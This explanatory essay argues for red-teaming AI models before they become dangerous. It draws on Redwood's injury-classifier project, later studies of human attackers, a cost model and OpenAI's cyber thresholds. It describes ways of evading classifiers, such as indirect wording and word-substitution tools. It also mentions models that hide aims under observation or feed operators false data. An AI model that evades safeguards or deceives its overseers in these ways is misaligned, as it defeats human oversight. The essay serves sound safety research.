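# Red teaming AI systems before their capabilities become dangerous

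## What red teaming is and how the case for doing it early runs

Red teaming, also called adversarial testing, is a search for a system's failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. With a large language model (a program, such as ChatGPT, that learns to write from a large amount of text), testers typically start with a list of things the model should never produce. They then try one prompt after another, changing tactics as they go, until the model produces something on the list or they run out of time.

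The term "red team" comes from American war games, in which commanders assigned some of their own forces to play the enemy. The team was called red because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Computer security specialists then adopted the term for hired attackers who break into an organisation's network to show it where its defences fail.

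Red teaming is fairly mature in computer security but much less settled in AI. Participants at a December 2024 workshop told Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) that no best practices existed yet.

The best-known official definition is in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developer's involvement. The flaws it lists include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that this is broader than the security sense of the term, because testing can qualify without an adversarial attack. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions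 of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The narrower sense, in which someone plays the adversary, is more useful for the argument below, because structured testing without an adversary is hard to distinguish from ordinary quality control.

### Three tests under one name

Even in the narrower sense, people use the term for tests of three different things: what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it misbehaves when nobody has pushed it to.

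A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best, whether or not it would normally do it. Beth Barnes, in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), mentions the harmless example of discovering that a language model can encode and decode Base64, a scheme that rewrites any data as a string of ordinary characters. Testers can check the model's answer in seconds, but on harder tasks they spend most of their effort helping the model.

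Barnes led the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Her team gave the model a task and some tools, watched where it failed, and asked whether it would have succeeded with slightly better tools. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web at the time, so a person clicked through pages following the model's instructions. Sometimes the testers had the model write several options and picked the most promising one, or they corrected a made-up fact by hand to see whether the rest of the plan then worked. Researchers call this elicitation, and a test that does too little of it will underestimate what the model can do.

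A safeguard is anything that keeps people from misusing a capable model, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, or limits on access. Testing one means trying to get past it. One example is a project that the nonprofit Redwood Research began in 2021 to build a model that continues short pieces of fiction without ever injuring a character. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Paul Christiano describes the core of it as a classifier, a second model that must recognise any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. The attackers look for injuries that the classifier misses. A missed injury in a story harms nobody, but the attackers do much the same thing they would do against a filter meant to prevent real harm.

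Red teaming can find misbehaviour that nobody prompted. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red teamers testing the speech mode of GPT-4o, a model that can listen and talk, found instances in which it unintentionally imitated the user's voice. No safeguard had to fail for this to happen, so testers need a wide range of situations in which to watch the model more than they need a clever attack. Unprompted misbehaviour can also be more serious. METR, formerly ARC's evaluation team, wrote in July 2026 that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) "sometimes take sophisticated actions in violation of human intent".

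CSET found that testers often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Confusing the two tests leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose a model fails to write working malicious code. It may be unable to, or it may have refused. The model would be safe in the hands of someone who can remove its refusals only if it is unable to write the code. This mattered less in 2023, because refusals were not yet much of an obstacle to Barnes and her team. Barnes still did not want to rely on refusals, because testers can try far fewer prompts than users will after release.

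The practical remedy is to test more than one version. OpenAI gives some red teamers a model without safeguards, to learn what it can do, and gives others the version it means to ship, to learn what still gets through the safeguards. But Ahmad and colleagues note that a model fresh from its initial training tends to be harder to use and less helpful, so testing an early version may not reveal abilities that the finished product has. Whichever version the testers get, a clean result is weak evidence, because failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists.

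Capability is also where developers and governments draw their lines. A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law says a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. ARC's threshold in 2023 was autonomous replication: could the model plausibly copy itself to another server and make the money to pay for hosting, assuming that no human tried to stop it? Executive Order 14110 contained something close to three such thresholds in its description of the models it was most concerned with. They covered

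- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and
- escaping human control through deception or obfuscation.

Under the order, a model met that description even if its developer supplied it with safeguards meant to block those uses. A model can therefore be past a dangerous threshold even though the version on sale refuses to help with them.

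### The argument for starting early

Christiano's post is one of the clearer early statements of the case. He hoped that leading AI companies would come to have large "adversarial evaluation departments", whose staff would try extremely hard to find situations in which a powerful model deliberately causes harm. Those departments would have to grow quickly as AI became more dangerous, and he thought this would go much better if they could build on teams that had been testing and developing methods for years. He had proposed the Redwood project and sat on Redwood Research's board, and he warned readers that this might bias him. Redwood chose projects in a similar way. Its staff imagined themselves or their colleagues later working in the safety department of a company building transformative AI, and asked what research in the meantime would help.

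Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows. Each premise carries a pointer to the section that tests it.

1. Today's AI systems cannot cause a catastrophe, however badly they fail. (See the end of this section, and for biology *What tests of biological risk found while models were weak*.)
2. Later systems may be able to. (See *How much time there is to prepare*.)
3. Testing well is a skill, and it takes time to build. (See *Whether practice on harmless models builds skill*, and for the time available *How much time there is to prepare*.)
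4. Practice on weak systems builds that skill. (See *Whether practice on harmless models builds skill* and *What carries over to stronger models*.)
5. The cost of practising is small beside the loss it may avert. (See *What early red teaming costs and what it displaces* and *Tests that caused harm themselves*.)

Therefore developers and researchers should red-team the systems they have now. *Rules that decide when a model must be tested* covers what "now" should mean for a company with a release schedule.

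Premise 1 supports early red teaming because mistakes do little damage when the model is harmless, even though testers will find nothing terrible. A red team working on a weak model can miss every important flaw, and the result is some embarrassment and perhaps an offensive paragraph. Without premise 1, premise 5 is harder to defend, since the practice itself may be dangerous.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which makes two claims. The first, that people who attack weak models get better at attacking weak models, is close to common sense. The second, that what they learn is still useful against a much stronger model, is open to doubt. A stronger model may fail in ways the weaker one could not, or it may recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

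The argument also depends on an assumption that the list leaves unstated, which is that building a competent red team takes longer than the notice developers are likely to get. If a company could build one in the few months between the first clear warning and the first dangerous model, it could wait for the warning. Nothing about AI guarantees that the assumption holds, and it could be true for one danger and false for another. Someone who knows how to test whether a model helps with computer intrusion doesn't necessarily know how to judge a laboratory protocol.

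Premise 5 has a different weakness. If the loss is large enough, almost any effort to prevent it looks small by comparison, so the same reasoning supports every kind of safety work that might help. A company with forty safety researchers can't use it to decide how many of them should attack models and how many should do other work.

### Who would do what

Christiano and Redwood Research would test early to gain practice. Others would test now because users can already lead a model, deliberately or accidentally, into hateful, pornographic or biased output, and a red team that finds these failures first can show the developer what to fix. Some would wait until tests can find something severe, because they think testing a harmless model mostly turns up flaws that will disappear by themselves. Others would put the effort into different safety work, particularly those who doubt that observing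 a model's behaviour can answer the question they care about most.

The case for testing AI systems for present harms does not depend on any of the five premises. OpenAI's red teamers found that "visual synonyms" could get past the defences against sexually explicit pictures in its DALL-E image generators, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. That was worth doing even if image generators never become dangerous. Such testing also gives a company some practice, though perhaps not the kind it will need later. Gillespie and colleagues report that critics call this kind of testing "security theater".

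The argument for waiting is that if models become more robust as they become more capable, just as their grammar has improved, then looking for flaws in a weak model is a poor use of time. FAR.AI, a research organisation, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that people working on AI safety had often assumed robustness would improve in this way, but that the evidence pointed the other way. Game-playing systems of the AlphaZero type, which are far better than any human within their narrow domain, had turned out to be highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. So had language models, which are general but less capable. These examples show that a system can be superhuman on average and still very weak in the worst case, but they do not show whether the specific flaws testers find in today's model will still be there in its successor.

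Buck Shlegeris states his doubt about behavioural testing in the title of an AI Alignment Forum post, "Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming". Scheming here means hiding one's aims while behaving well under observation. Someone who shares this doubt can still value red teaming against misuse, because there the tester has to find out what an attacker could extract from the model, and any hidden aims the model has matter little.

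### Which systems count as "present-day"

Premise 1 contains the word "today", so it has to be checked again every time somebody uses the argument.

In 2022 and 2023, people widely accepted that no existing model was capable enough to pose very large risks, and this included people who worked on AI risk. In *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, published on 17 March 2023, the week of GPT-4's release, Barnes wrote that ARC did not think "today's systems" were that capable, but that this could change quickly. Three months later she told an interviewer that ARC was not concerned about models smaller than GPT-4, but that anything significantly more capable needed close checking. ARC had as much reason as anyone to raise the alarm if it saw grounds to, so its agreement is decent evidence that the models of the time did not pose very large risks.

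The case for early red teaming assumes that models do not yet have dangerous capabilities. By autumn 2026, this was no longer true of the strongest models in cyber attack. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. Developers still deny that their models have become dangerous in some other areas. For example, Anthropic judged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 fell short of Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

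That judgement does not mean the model is harmless. In the same document, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could make them considerably better at harmful work than they would be with other resources. Anthropic also chose the threshold and decided which side of it the model was on. A model below a developer's threshold may still be some way above the level that premise 1 referred to in 2022.

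Whether AI is still too weak to be dangerous therefore depends on the model and the capability. A small model released in 2026 may satisfy premise 1 for every danger on the executive order's list, while the strongest model of the same month fails it for cyber attack and remains in dispute for biology. Where the premise still holds, the original argument for practice applies. Where it has failed, developers need to test because the model might do serious damage, and they have to run the test with care appropriate to that risk.

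Barnes warned in 2023 that the capabilities of existing models might be very different a year later even if the companies did nothing, because outsiders keep finding better prompts and building better tools for them. A finding that a model is too weak to matter therefore applies only to that model with the prompts and tools available when it was tested.

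## Whether practice on harmless models builds skill

By 2022 Redwood Research had turned its habit of planning for a future safety team into a rule of thumb, which was to look for challenges that resemble the ones such a team will face but can be studied with current models. Its staff accepted that this might do little to make current AI products safer or more useful. Their fiction project, the injury filter, followed the rule closely. It is a good case for judging whether practice on harmless models helps, because the team published detailed results and then criticised them in public.

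### How the injury filter worked

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues studied a system that had to read three sentences of a story and add a fourth in which nobody was injured. They counted anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise as an injury, including illness and death. An injury stood in for a catastrophe that an advanced AI system must never cause, however unusual the situation.

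The system had two models. A generator, which the team had trained on a large archive of fan fiction, wrote candidate sentences. A classifier then scored how likely each candidate was to contain a new injury. If the score was above roughly 0.2 per cent, the system discarded the candidate and drew another. This strict cut-off also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but it had little effect on quality. People who compared filtered with unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered one about 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

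No computer program could reliably decide whether a sentence contained an injury, so the team hired people to judge. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, defended this choice in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He expected that a future safety team would also have to prevent harms that nobody can define in code. If his team had used an automatic judge, they might have been tempted to consult it many thousands of times, which a team relying on slow human judgement can't do.

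The team used adversarial training, in which developers collect inputs on which a model fails and train it on them so that it stops failing. They began with a classifier trained on 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, each labeled for whether it contained an injury. Three kinds of attacker then took turns trying to make the classifier fail.

1. Contractors wrote short stories by hand on a web page where they could check the classifier's score. They could submit a story once the score fell below 5 per cent, provided they still believed that somebody got hurt in it. This gave the team 1,492 snippets for training.
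2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those stories with new names and details. The team discarded every version that the classifier already caught, and people checked the rest. This gave 12,514 snippets.
3. Contractors edited violent snippets with a special tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score, and clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This gave 4,904 snippets.

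After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything it had collected so far. To keep the comparison fair, it removed one ordinary snippet for each snippet it added, so every classifier trained on the same number of snippets.

### How much harder the filter became to beat

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifiers on about 100,000 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. The team estimated that the filtered system would produce an injury 0.003 per cent of the time before adversarial training and 0.002 per cent after it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from zero to 0.007 per cent and from zero to just under 0.006 per cent, so the drop is not evidence of an improvement.

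The two estimates differ because the classifiers missed partly different snippets, and some snippets count for more than others. The system keeps drawing sentences until one passes. A prompt for which the classifier rejects nearly everything will therefore usually still produce an output in use, even though it contributes few accepted snippets to a test. The team corrected for this with a weighted average:

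$$\hat{F} = \frac{\sum w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum w(x)}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1}{\hat{p}(x)}$$

The sums run over the snippets that the classifier accepted, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and a new sentence $y$. The variable $c$ is 1 if people judged the sentence injurious and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the share of 100 sampled continuations of the prompt that the classifier accepts. Because there were only two misses, a single heavily weighted prompt can change the estimate considerably.

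Against deliberate attack the team did find an improvement. It measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

In the main experiment, where the contractors had the tool, the team assigned each of them a classifier at random every day without telling them which one it was. The final classifier withstood most of the attacks that had beaten earlier classifiers. Attacks that beat the final one worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that the training had closed some holes without opening many new ones.

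These times are a decent argument for using adversaries. At a failure rate of 0.003 per cent, someone sampling ordinary text at random would have to check around 30,000 snippets to find one failure, while a contractor without any special tool needed 20 minutes. Most of the gain over random search therefore came from having a person try to cause a failure, rather than from the tool. The comparison somewhat overstates the contractors' advantage, because they could write any fourth sentence they liked, including ones the generator would probably never have produced.

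As a defence, though, the result was weak. The team had hoped for "many nines" of reliability, meaning 99.99 per cent or better even under attack, but had only doubled the time an attacker needed to find a failure. One reader of the announcement had hoped that robustness would rise by many orders of magnitude, until an unaided person could not find a failure. Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

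### What the team said it had learned

A month later, Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive, and that Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. The final classifier still made blatant mistakes. Using the editing tool, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man dies instantly and unmistakably, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury. Ziegler wrote that the project had "value as a learning experience" but had produced much less progress than the team had hoped.

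Some of the lessons are about how to direct attackers. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they gradually moved toward borderline injuries. In one typical submission, the new sentence only hints that a character's companion cut somebody's throat the day before. Ziegler was not surprised that blatant failures remained, because the classifier had trained on few of them. He thought paying contractors for the worst injury they could get past the filter would have worked better.

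Contractors also found a few simple tactics and kept reusing them. The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors had little reason to look for other tactics. Frequent retraining would have blocked each tactic soon after it appeared. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the look of these particular attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with AI agents, where retraining a model on the output of a more successful attacker does not necessarily make the model more robust.

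The classifier may also have been too small to learn what the contractors were teaching it. Much of its ability to catch injurious snippets depended on the team's very strict cut-off. At an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent, it passed more than 99 per cent of held-out tool-assisted snippets as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious.

The lesson that matters most to the case for early red teaming concerns the choice of task, because a filter can miss an injury simply by not understanding the sentence. In the 2023 discussion of the project, a commenter gave the example "his mitochondria were liberated", which only a reader who knows some biology would recognize as serious harm. A larger model would catch more such sentences without any progress on safety. When a reader asked GPT-3 to go through the 40-minute passage step by step, it found the violence. Ziegler's team replied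 that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model, and that the useful question was how easily someone with the tool could find a failure in GPT-3 itself.

Redwood's staff worry about catastrophes that only a very capable model could cause, such as hacking into the data centre where it runs and feeding the operators false data so that everything looks normal. A model could avoid causing such a catastrophe simply by not trying. Ziegler suggested that the fiction task would have been closer to this if the team had counted only vividly described injuries as failures and had trained the generator itself to avoid them instead of filtering its output. A weak model would then almost never have failed, and a model that did fail would have had to know how to describe an injury.

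The distinction also affects what the attackers were practising. People beat a filter that doesn't understand enough by finding obscure or indirect wording. Months of that practice may do little to prepare them to test whether a competent model will do something terrible, which requires finding situations in which it would choose to. The contractors probably got quicker at writing ambiguous fan fiction, but it is much less clear whether that would have made them more useful to a safety team some years later.

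### The dispute of 2023

In the spring of 2023, critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk write. They called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial inputs. Even with the best defence, a classifier tested on a standard set of photographs was right less than half the time when an attacker made barely visible changes to them. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading more of this work and talking to its researchers.

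Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, thought Redwood's project was much closer to earlier work on text than to work on photographs. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already asked people to write text that fooled a language model, then trained the model on that text. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, accepted the comparison but replied that a model of Meta's had been easier to beat. He had beaten it by hand in about ten minutes but needed the editing tool to beat Redwood's classifier. Contractors without the tool did beat Redwood's classifier, in 44 minutes on average, so the difference is one of degree. Hendrycks guessed that perhaps a hundred papers had used this approach before Redwood, but he thought it was still underexplored and was happy that Redwood had looked into it.

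His larger objection was that nobody had shown by measurement that this kind of research advances safety more than capability. If training against attacks also makes models more useful in general, the research could speed up the development of dangerous models while preparing people to test them.

Another commenter replied that people in the future will need to be good at finding places where models behave in obviously undesirable ways, understanding the limits of such tests, and predicting what happens when developers train on the failures. This ability may not improve automatically as models get better, because it seems to depend on the knowledge of individuals and institutions. The commenter therefore argued that people should practise a lot, share what they learn and build a larger community with relevant experience. They did not think research in general speeds up capabilities enough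 to be a meaningful drawback. They added that all claims that one line of research favours safety over capability seemed weakly supported, and that the best available guide was the common-sense view that people tend to get better at what they practise.

Hendrycks answered that common sense is too unreliable in deep learning, where researchers often can't explain a finding even in hindsight. He added that he still didn't understand why the methods in some of his own papers worked. In his view, researchers who say their work favours safety should measure its effect on both the safety problem and general capabilities. The results are reasonable evidence for the claim if only the safety measure changes, and count against it if the capability measures change too.

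The two were partly arguing about different things. The commenter's main claim was about whether people learn. Hendrycks wanted to know whether the research helps safety more than capability, which it might not do even if everyone involved became an excellent tester. For instance, a company could use its red team's findings to make a model reliable enough to sell for more demanding work, then spend the proceeds on a stronger model.

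Common sense is a better guide to whether people learn than to how neural networks behave, since people have a very long record of getting better at things by doing them. But it doesn't tell us how large the improvement is or how soon it arrives. Redwood's own record gives Hendrycks some support here, because the people who built the word replacement tool and used it for months greatly overestimated how much it helped their contractors. Before his team had measured the effect properly, Ziegler thought the tool made attackers something like ten times faster. The measured times in the table show a speedup of 1.5 times for the original classifier and 1.7 times for the final one. The team did report, without measurements, that the tool helped far more with blatant failures.

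The claim that the ability does not improve automatically with the models has also become harder to defend. In 2022 Redwood tried to train a language model to write attacks on the filter and gave up, partly because the model kept producing similar examples. By July 2026, *GPT-Red* (2026) had reported that an automated attacker had a higher success rate than human red teamers on one set of tasks. However, the attacker's developers had trained it specifically to attack, and they did not claim that it was better everywhere.

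### Whether a failed project counts as practice

Jacob Steinhardt, a UC Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected to how the critics judged research. He wrote that when any ambitious project fails, somebody can tell a convincing story in which the failure was obvious all along. Other researchers had told him that several of his most successful projects would predictably fail. He thought the injury project had posed an interesting problem, and he did not want to discourage Redwood or anyone else from choosing problems the same way.

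He did think that the team had executed it badly. It had taken on two hard goals at once: defending against any input an attacker could think of, and doing so for a kind of harm that only people can recognise. Redwood cared mainly about the first and should have started with the simplest version of it. After finishing the paper, the team spent several months on simpler tasks that a computer could check, made less progress than it wanted and stopped. Steinhardt thought it could have decided to stop in one or two months. Some of the delay came from not knowing earlier research well enough. For example, the team spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem.

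The critics agreed that the team's choice of problem was reasonable, but thought more reading might have given the team a new idea for tackling it. They conceded that researchers who read too much first may dismiss ideas too easily and learn less from experiments.

Steinhardt, an adviser who knew the field well and had worked closely with Redwood's team, guessed that Redwood would be a lot faster if it did the project a second time. He also had the impression that its staff now took related research more seriously. If he was right, practice had built skill, but Redwood had stopped pursuing this line of work, so his guess went untested.

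The injury project is only one case, and it is easy to read too much into it. The team said they had learned a lot, but their project had fallen short, which gave them an obvious reason to look for something of value in it. They may well have been right, but a team that spent the same months on another ambitious machine-learning project would also have learned to start simple, retrain often and read the literature. Those lessons are valuable, but they are mostly about running research, and only the lessons about directing attackers are specific to red teaming.

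The field also loses skill when trained testers leave it. The critics counted around ten people who had left Redwood through layoffs and other departures by 2023. Testers who move to another safety organisation keep their skills in the field, and there is some evidence that this happened with people Redwood had trained. A member of ARC Evals, the team that had just tested GPT-4, wrote in the same discussion that Redwood's training programmes and other community work had been the team's largest single source of recruits, with three employees and two people on trial. The writer disclosed being socially close to Redwood. These recruits are a reason to build organisations early even if attacking the injury filter taught people little, since most of Redwood's teaching covered more general machine-learning skills.

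### Whether testers improve with experience

Redwood's paper has one comparison between testers of different backgrounds. Most of the failures that contractors found involved indirect injuries. Using the same tool, one of the researchers took about an hour to produce a passage in which a character's "heart exploded", an explicit injury that the filter missed. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the researchers' different rules of thumb for finding failures, and concluded that they needed to train human adversaries better.

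This is weak evidence, because it is a single success by a single person. The researcher wanted a blatant injury, whereas the contractors' instructions led them towards borderline ones. The researcher also knew how the classifier worked and had colleagues who had built it. Any of these could explain the difference, even if the researcher had no more practice at attacking models than the contractors.

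The share of attacks confirmed to contain an injury rose during the project, but this isn't clear evidence that contractors learned. When other people checked the contractors' handwritten attacks, they agreed that there was an injury in 46 per cent of the training examples, compared with 62 per cent of the later attacks made with the tool. The tool gave contractors a violent snippet to start from, so more of their submissions would have contained an injury even if nobody had improved. The timed experiment can't show whether contractors improved either, because the team randomised which classifier each contractor attacked so that differences between contractors would not distort the comparison between classifiers.

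A proper test would compare experienced testers with beginners, giving both groups the same model, tools, instructions and time limit. Following the same beginners over several months would be better, because people who have stayed in the job may have been good at it from the start. The model would have to stay the same throughout those months, because if each new version is harder to break, the testers' success rate may fall even as their skill improves.

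Researchers can run experiments of the necessary size. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which deals with training models to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, had 127 remote workers in the United States attack two versions of GPT-5-Mini and refine their attacks as they went. The workers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the ordinary version and 11.7 per cent against the version with the extra training, although they made more attempts per task against the latter (an average of 52, compared with 33). Adding a monitor that checked the trained model's output reduced their success rate to 7.1 per cent.

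This is a modern counterpart to Redwood's result, and the improvement looks larger. Success per attempt fell from 1.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent, nearly a factor of four, while the time in Redwood's experiment doubled from 13 to 26 minutes. The tasks and measures are too different for a direct comparison, though, and both experiments measured the defence rather than the workers' skill. To measure skill, researchers would give the same unchanging model to workers with different amounts of experience.

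Developers seem to think experience is relevant when they recruit. Anthropic sought people to attack its constitutional classifiers, a set of filters meant to stop users from getting past a model's safeguards. It asked applicants to describe themselves as newcomers, part-time hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn a living by finding security flaws for rewards. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had attacked language models before. This doesn't establish whether the full-time hunters found more flaws than the hobbyists, and people's descriptions of their own expertise are a rough measure at best.

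For some failures, long practice may matter less than first-hand experience of the harm. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 45-minute sessions in which 20 people from groups targeted by stereotypes tried to draw harmful output from a language model. The researchers judged 52 of the 82 attempts successful (63 per cent), 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Each person averaged 2.6 successful attacks, usually over several turns of conversation. The success rate would be more informative alongside that of trained testers attacking the same model. Even so, if people can do this well within an hour, a company that wants to find stereotyping has less need of a team with years of practice. Cyber attack and biology are presumably different, because testers need technical training to tell whether an answer is any good.

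This bears on the assumption that building a competent red team takes longer than the warning developers will get. The assumption may be false for harms that many people can recognise and that models produce fairly readily. It is more plausible where failures are rare or where only a specialist can judge them. Training such a specialist takes years, but most of that time goes into learning biology or computer security, which people can do without a language model to attack. Learning the rest, about models, might take weeks or a year, and none of these experiments gives a figure.

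Current working conditions may also limit how well red teamers learn. Redwood's contractors had unusually good feedback because the classifier's score changed as they edited, so they knew at once whether they were getting closer. Someone who attacks a finished product may see only a refusal, and may never learn whether an answer that looked dangerous would have worked. *Red-teaming*, a newsletter post by a practising red teamer, reports that "most red-teamers today learn by doing" and that each organisation develops its own methods and scoring rules largely in isolation. The writer wants formal training and more sharing of results, as in computer security, where individual hackers once worked everything out for themselves and professionals now have certificates and common catalogues of attacks. Until red teamers have something similar, two exercises on the same model can differ completely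 in scope, access and timetable, and a team that finds more flaws this year than last will struggle to tell whether its skill has improved.

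## How much time there is to prepare

The case for starting early rests on the assumption that a competent red team takes longer to build than the notice developers will get. Testing this requires comparing the time needed to build the team with the lead time, which runs from the start of preparation to the day a model crosses a danger threshold.

Nobody knows either length well, but some simple arithmetic shows which of the unknowns matter most.

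### A simple model of when to start

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from the literature. Suppose a developer can either begin an early programme now or do nothing until it notices that one of its models has crossed a threshold. Let

- $B$ be the months it takes to build working tests and safeguards,
- $T$ be the months until a model crosses the threshold, which nobody knows in advance,
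- $d$ be the delay in noticing the crossing if nobody is testing,
- $f$ be the carry-over, the share of the early work that still works on the dangerous model,
- $c$ be the monthly cost of the early programme, and
- $L$ be the monthly loss from running a dangerous system unprepared.

A developer that waits will spend $d$ months unaware of the problem and another $B$ months building, so it runs unprepared for $d + B$ months. A developer that starts now notices the crossing at once, which saves $d$. By then it has also done $T$ months of building, or $B$ months if it has finished, and a share $f$ of that work is still good. The early programme costs $c$ a month until the crossing, after which either developer would have to pay for testing. Averaging over the possible values of $T$ (the average is written $E$), starting now pays if

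$$L\,\bigl(f\,E[\min(B,T)] + d\bigr) > c\,E[T]$$

Now suppose $B$ is 18 months, $d$ is 3 months, $f$ is 0.5, and $T$ is equally likely to be 6, 24 or 60 months.

| Months until the crossing | Months of building done by then | Unprepared months avoided | Months of programme cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| 24 | 18 | 0.5 × 18 + 3 = 12 | 24 |
| 60 | 18 | 0.5 × 18 + 3 = 12 | 60 |
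| Average | 14 | 10 | 30 |

The developer avoids 10 unprepared months on average and pays for 30 months of the programme, so starting now is worthwhile if $L$ is more than 3 times $c$. If nothing carries over, the programme only provides a warning. It then avoids 3 unprepared months for the same cost, so $L$ must be more than 10 times $c$.

The case for waiting is clearest when the developer knows $T$. If $T$ is 60 and building takes 18 months, the best time to start is month 42. Starting now would avoid the same 12 unprepared months, but the developer would pay for 60 months of the programme instead of 18. (Starting even later than month 42 makes sense only if $L$ is less than twice $c$, because each month of preparation would then cost more than it saves.) The models available in month 42 would also resemble the dangerous model more closely than today's do, so more of the work might carry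 over.

But a developer that doesn't know $T$ may plan to start in month 42 and find that a model crosses the threshold in month 6. With the three equally likely dates, this plan avoids 4 unprepared months on average, and the developer pays for 6 months of the programme. Starting now is better than this plan only if $L$ is more than 4 times $c$. So if $L$ were 3.5 times $c$, the developer should wait until month 42, even though starting now would be better than having no early programme.

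The model leaves out several things. One is that work that carries over doesn't have to be done again, which saves an average of 7 months of building in the example. If building costs $c$ a month whenever it happens, the net cost of starting now falls from 30 months of building to 23, and $L$ needs to be only 2.3 times $c$.

The monthly loss would not be constant either, since it would presumably grow as more people used the model. A careful developer might also stop using the model while building safeguards, in which case $L$ is mostly the loss from delay.

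The model also includes only one developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open models (models that anyone can download and run) performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Once an open model has the same dangerous ability, anyone can get it despite the filters a company puts on its own product. Banks and hospitals also have to prepare, so they have a second deadline a few months after the first.

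### When models crossed OpenAI's cyber thresholds

Cyber attack has the clearest record of models reaching dangerous levels of capability. OpenAI judges its models against its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and later wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that this was well before models came near those levels.

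OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model can either develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. It rates a model Critical if the model can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

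In September 2025 OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5-Codex System Card* that this programming model was stronger at cyber tasks than its predecessors but still below the High threshold. In November it reached the same verdict on the model's successor in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, but now expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". Results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string of text, supported this forecast. OpenAI's models had gone from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November.

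OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. This is sensible when $T$ is unknown, because the company no longer has to guess which model will cross the threshold first, though it may restrict some models unnecessarily.

The policy mattered within two months, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

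OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the definition of Critical.

A company that started preparing when OpenAI published its framework had about 26 months before High and 33 before Critical, both well over the 18 months of building in the example. One that waited for the first explicit warning, in November 2025, had less than three months before High and about ten before Critical.

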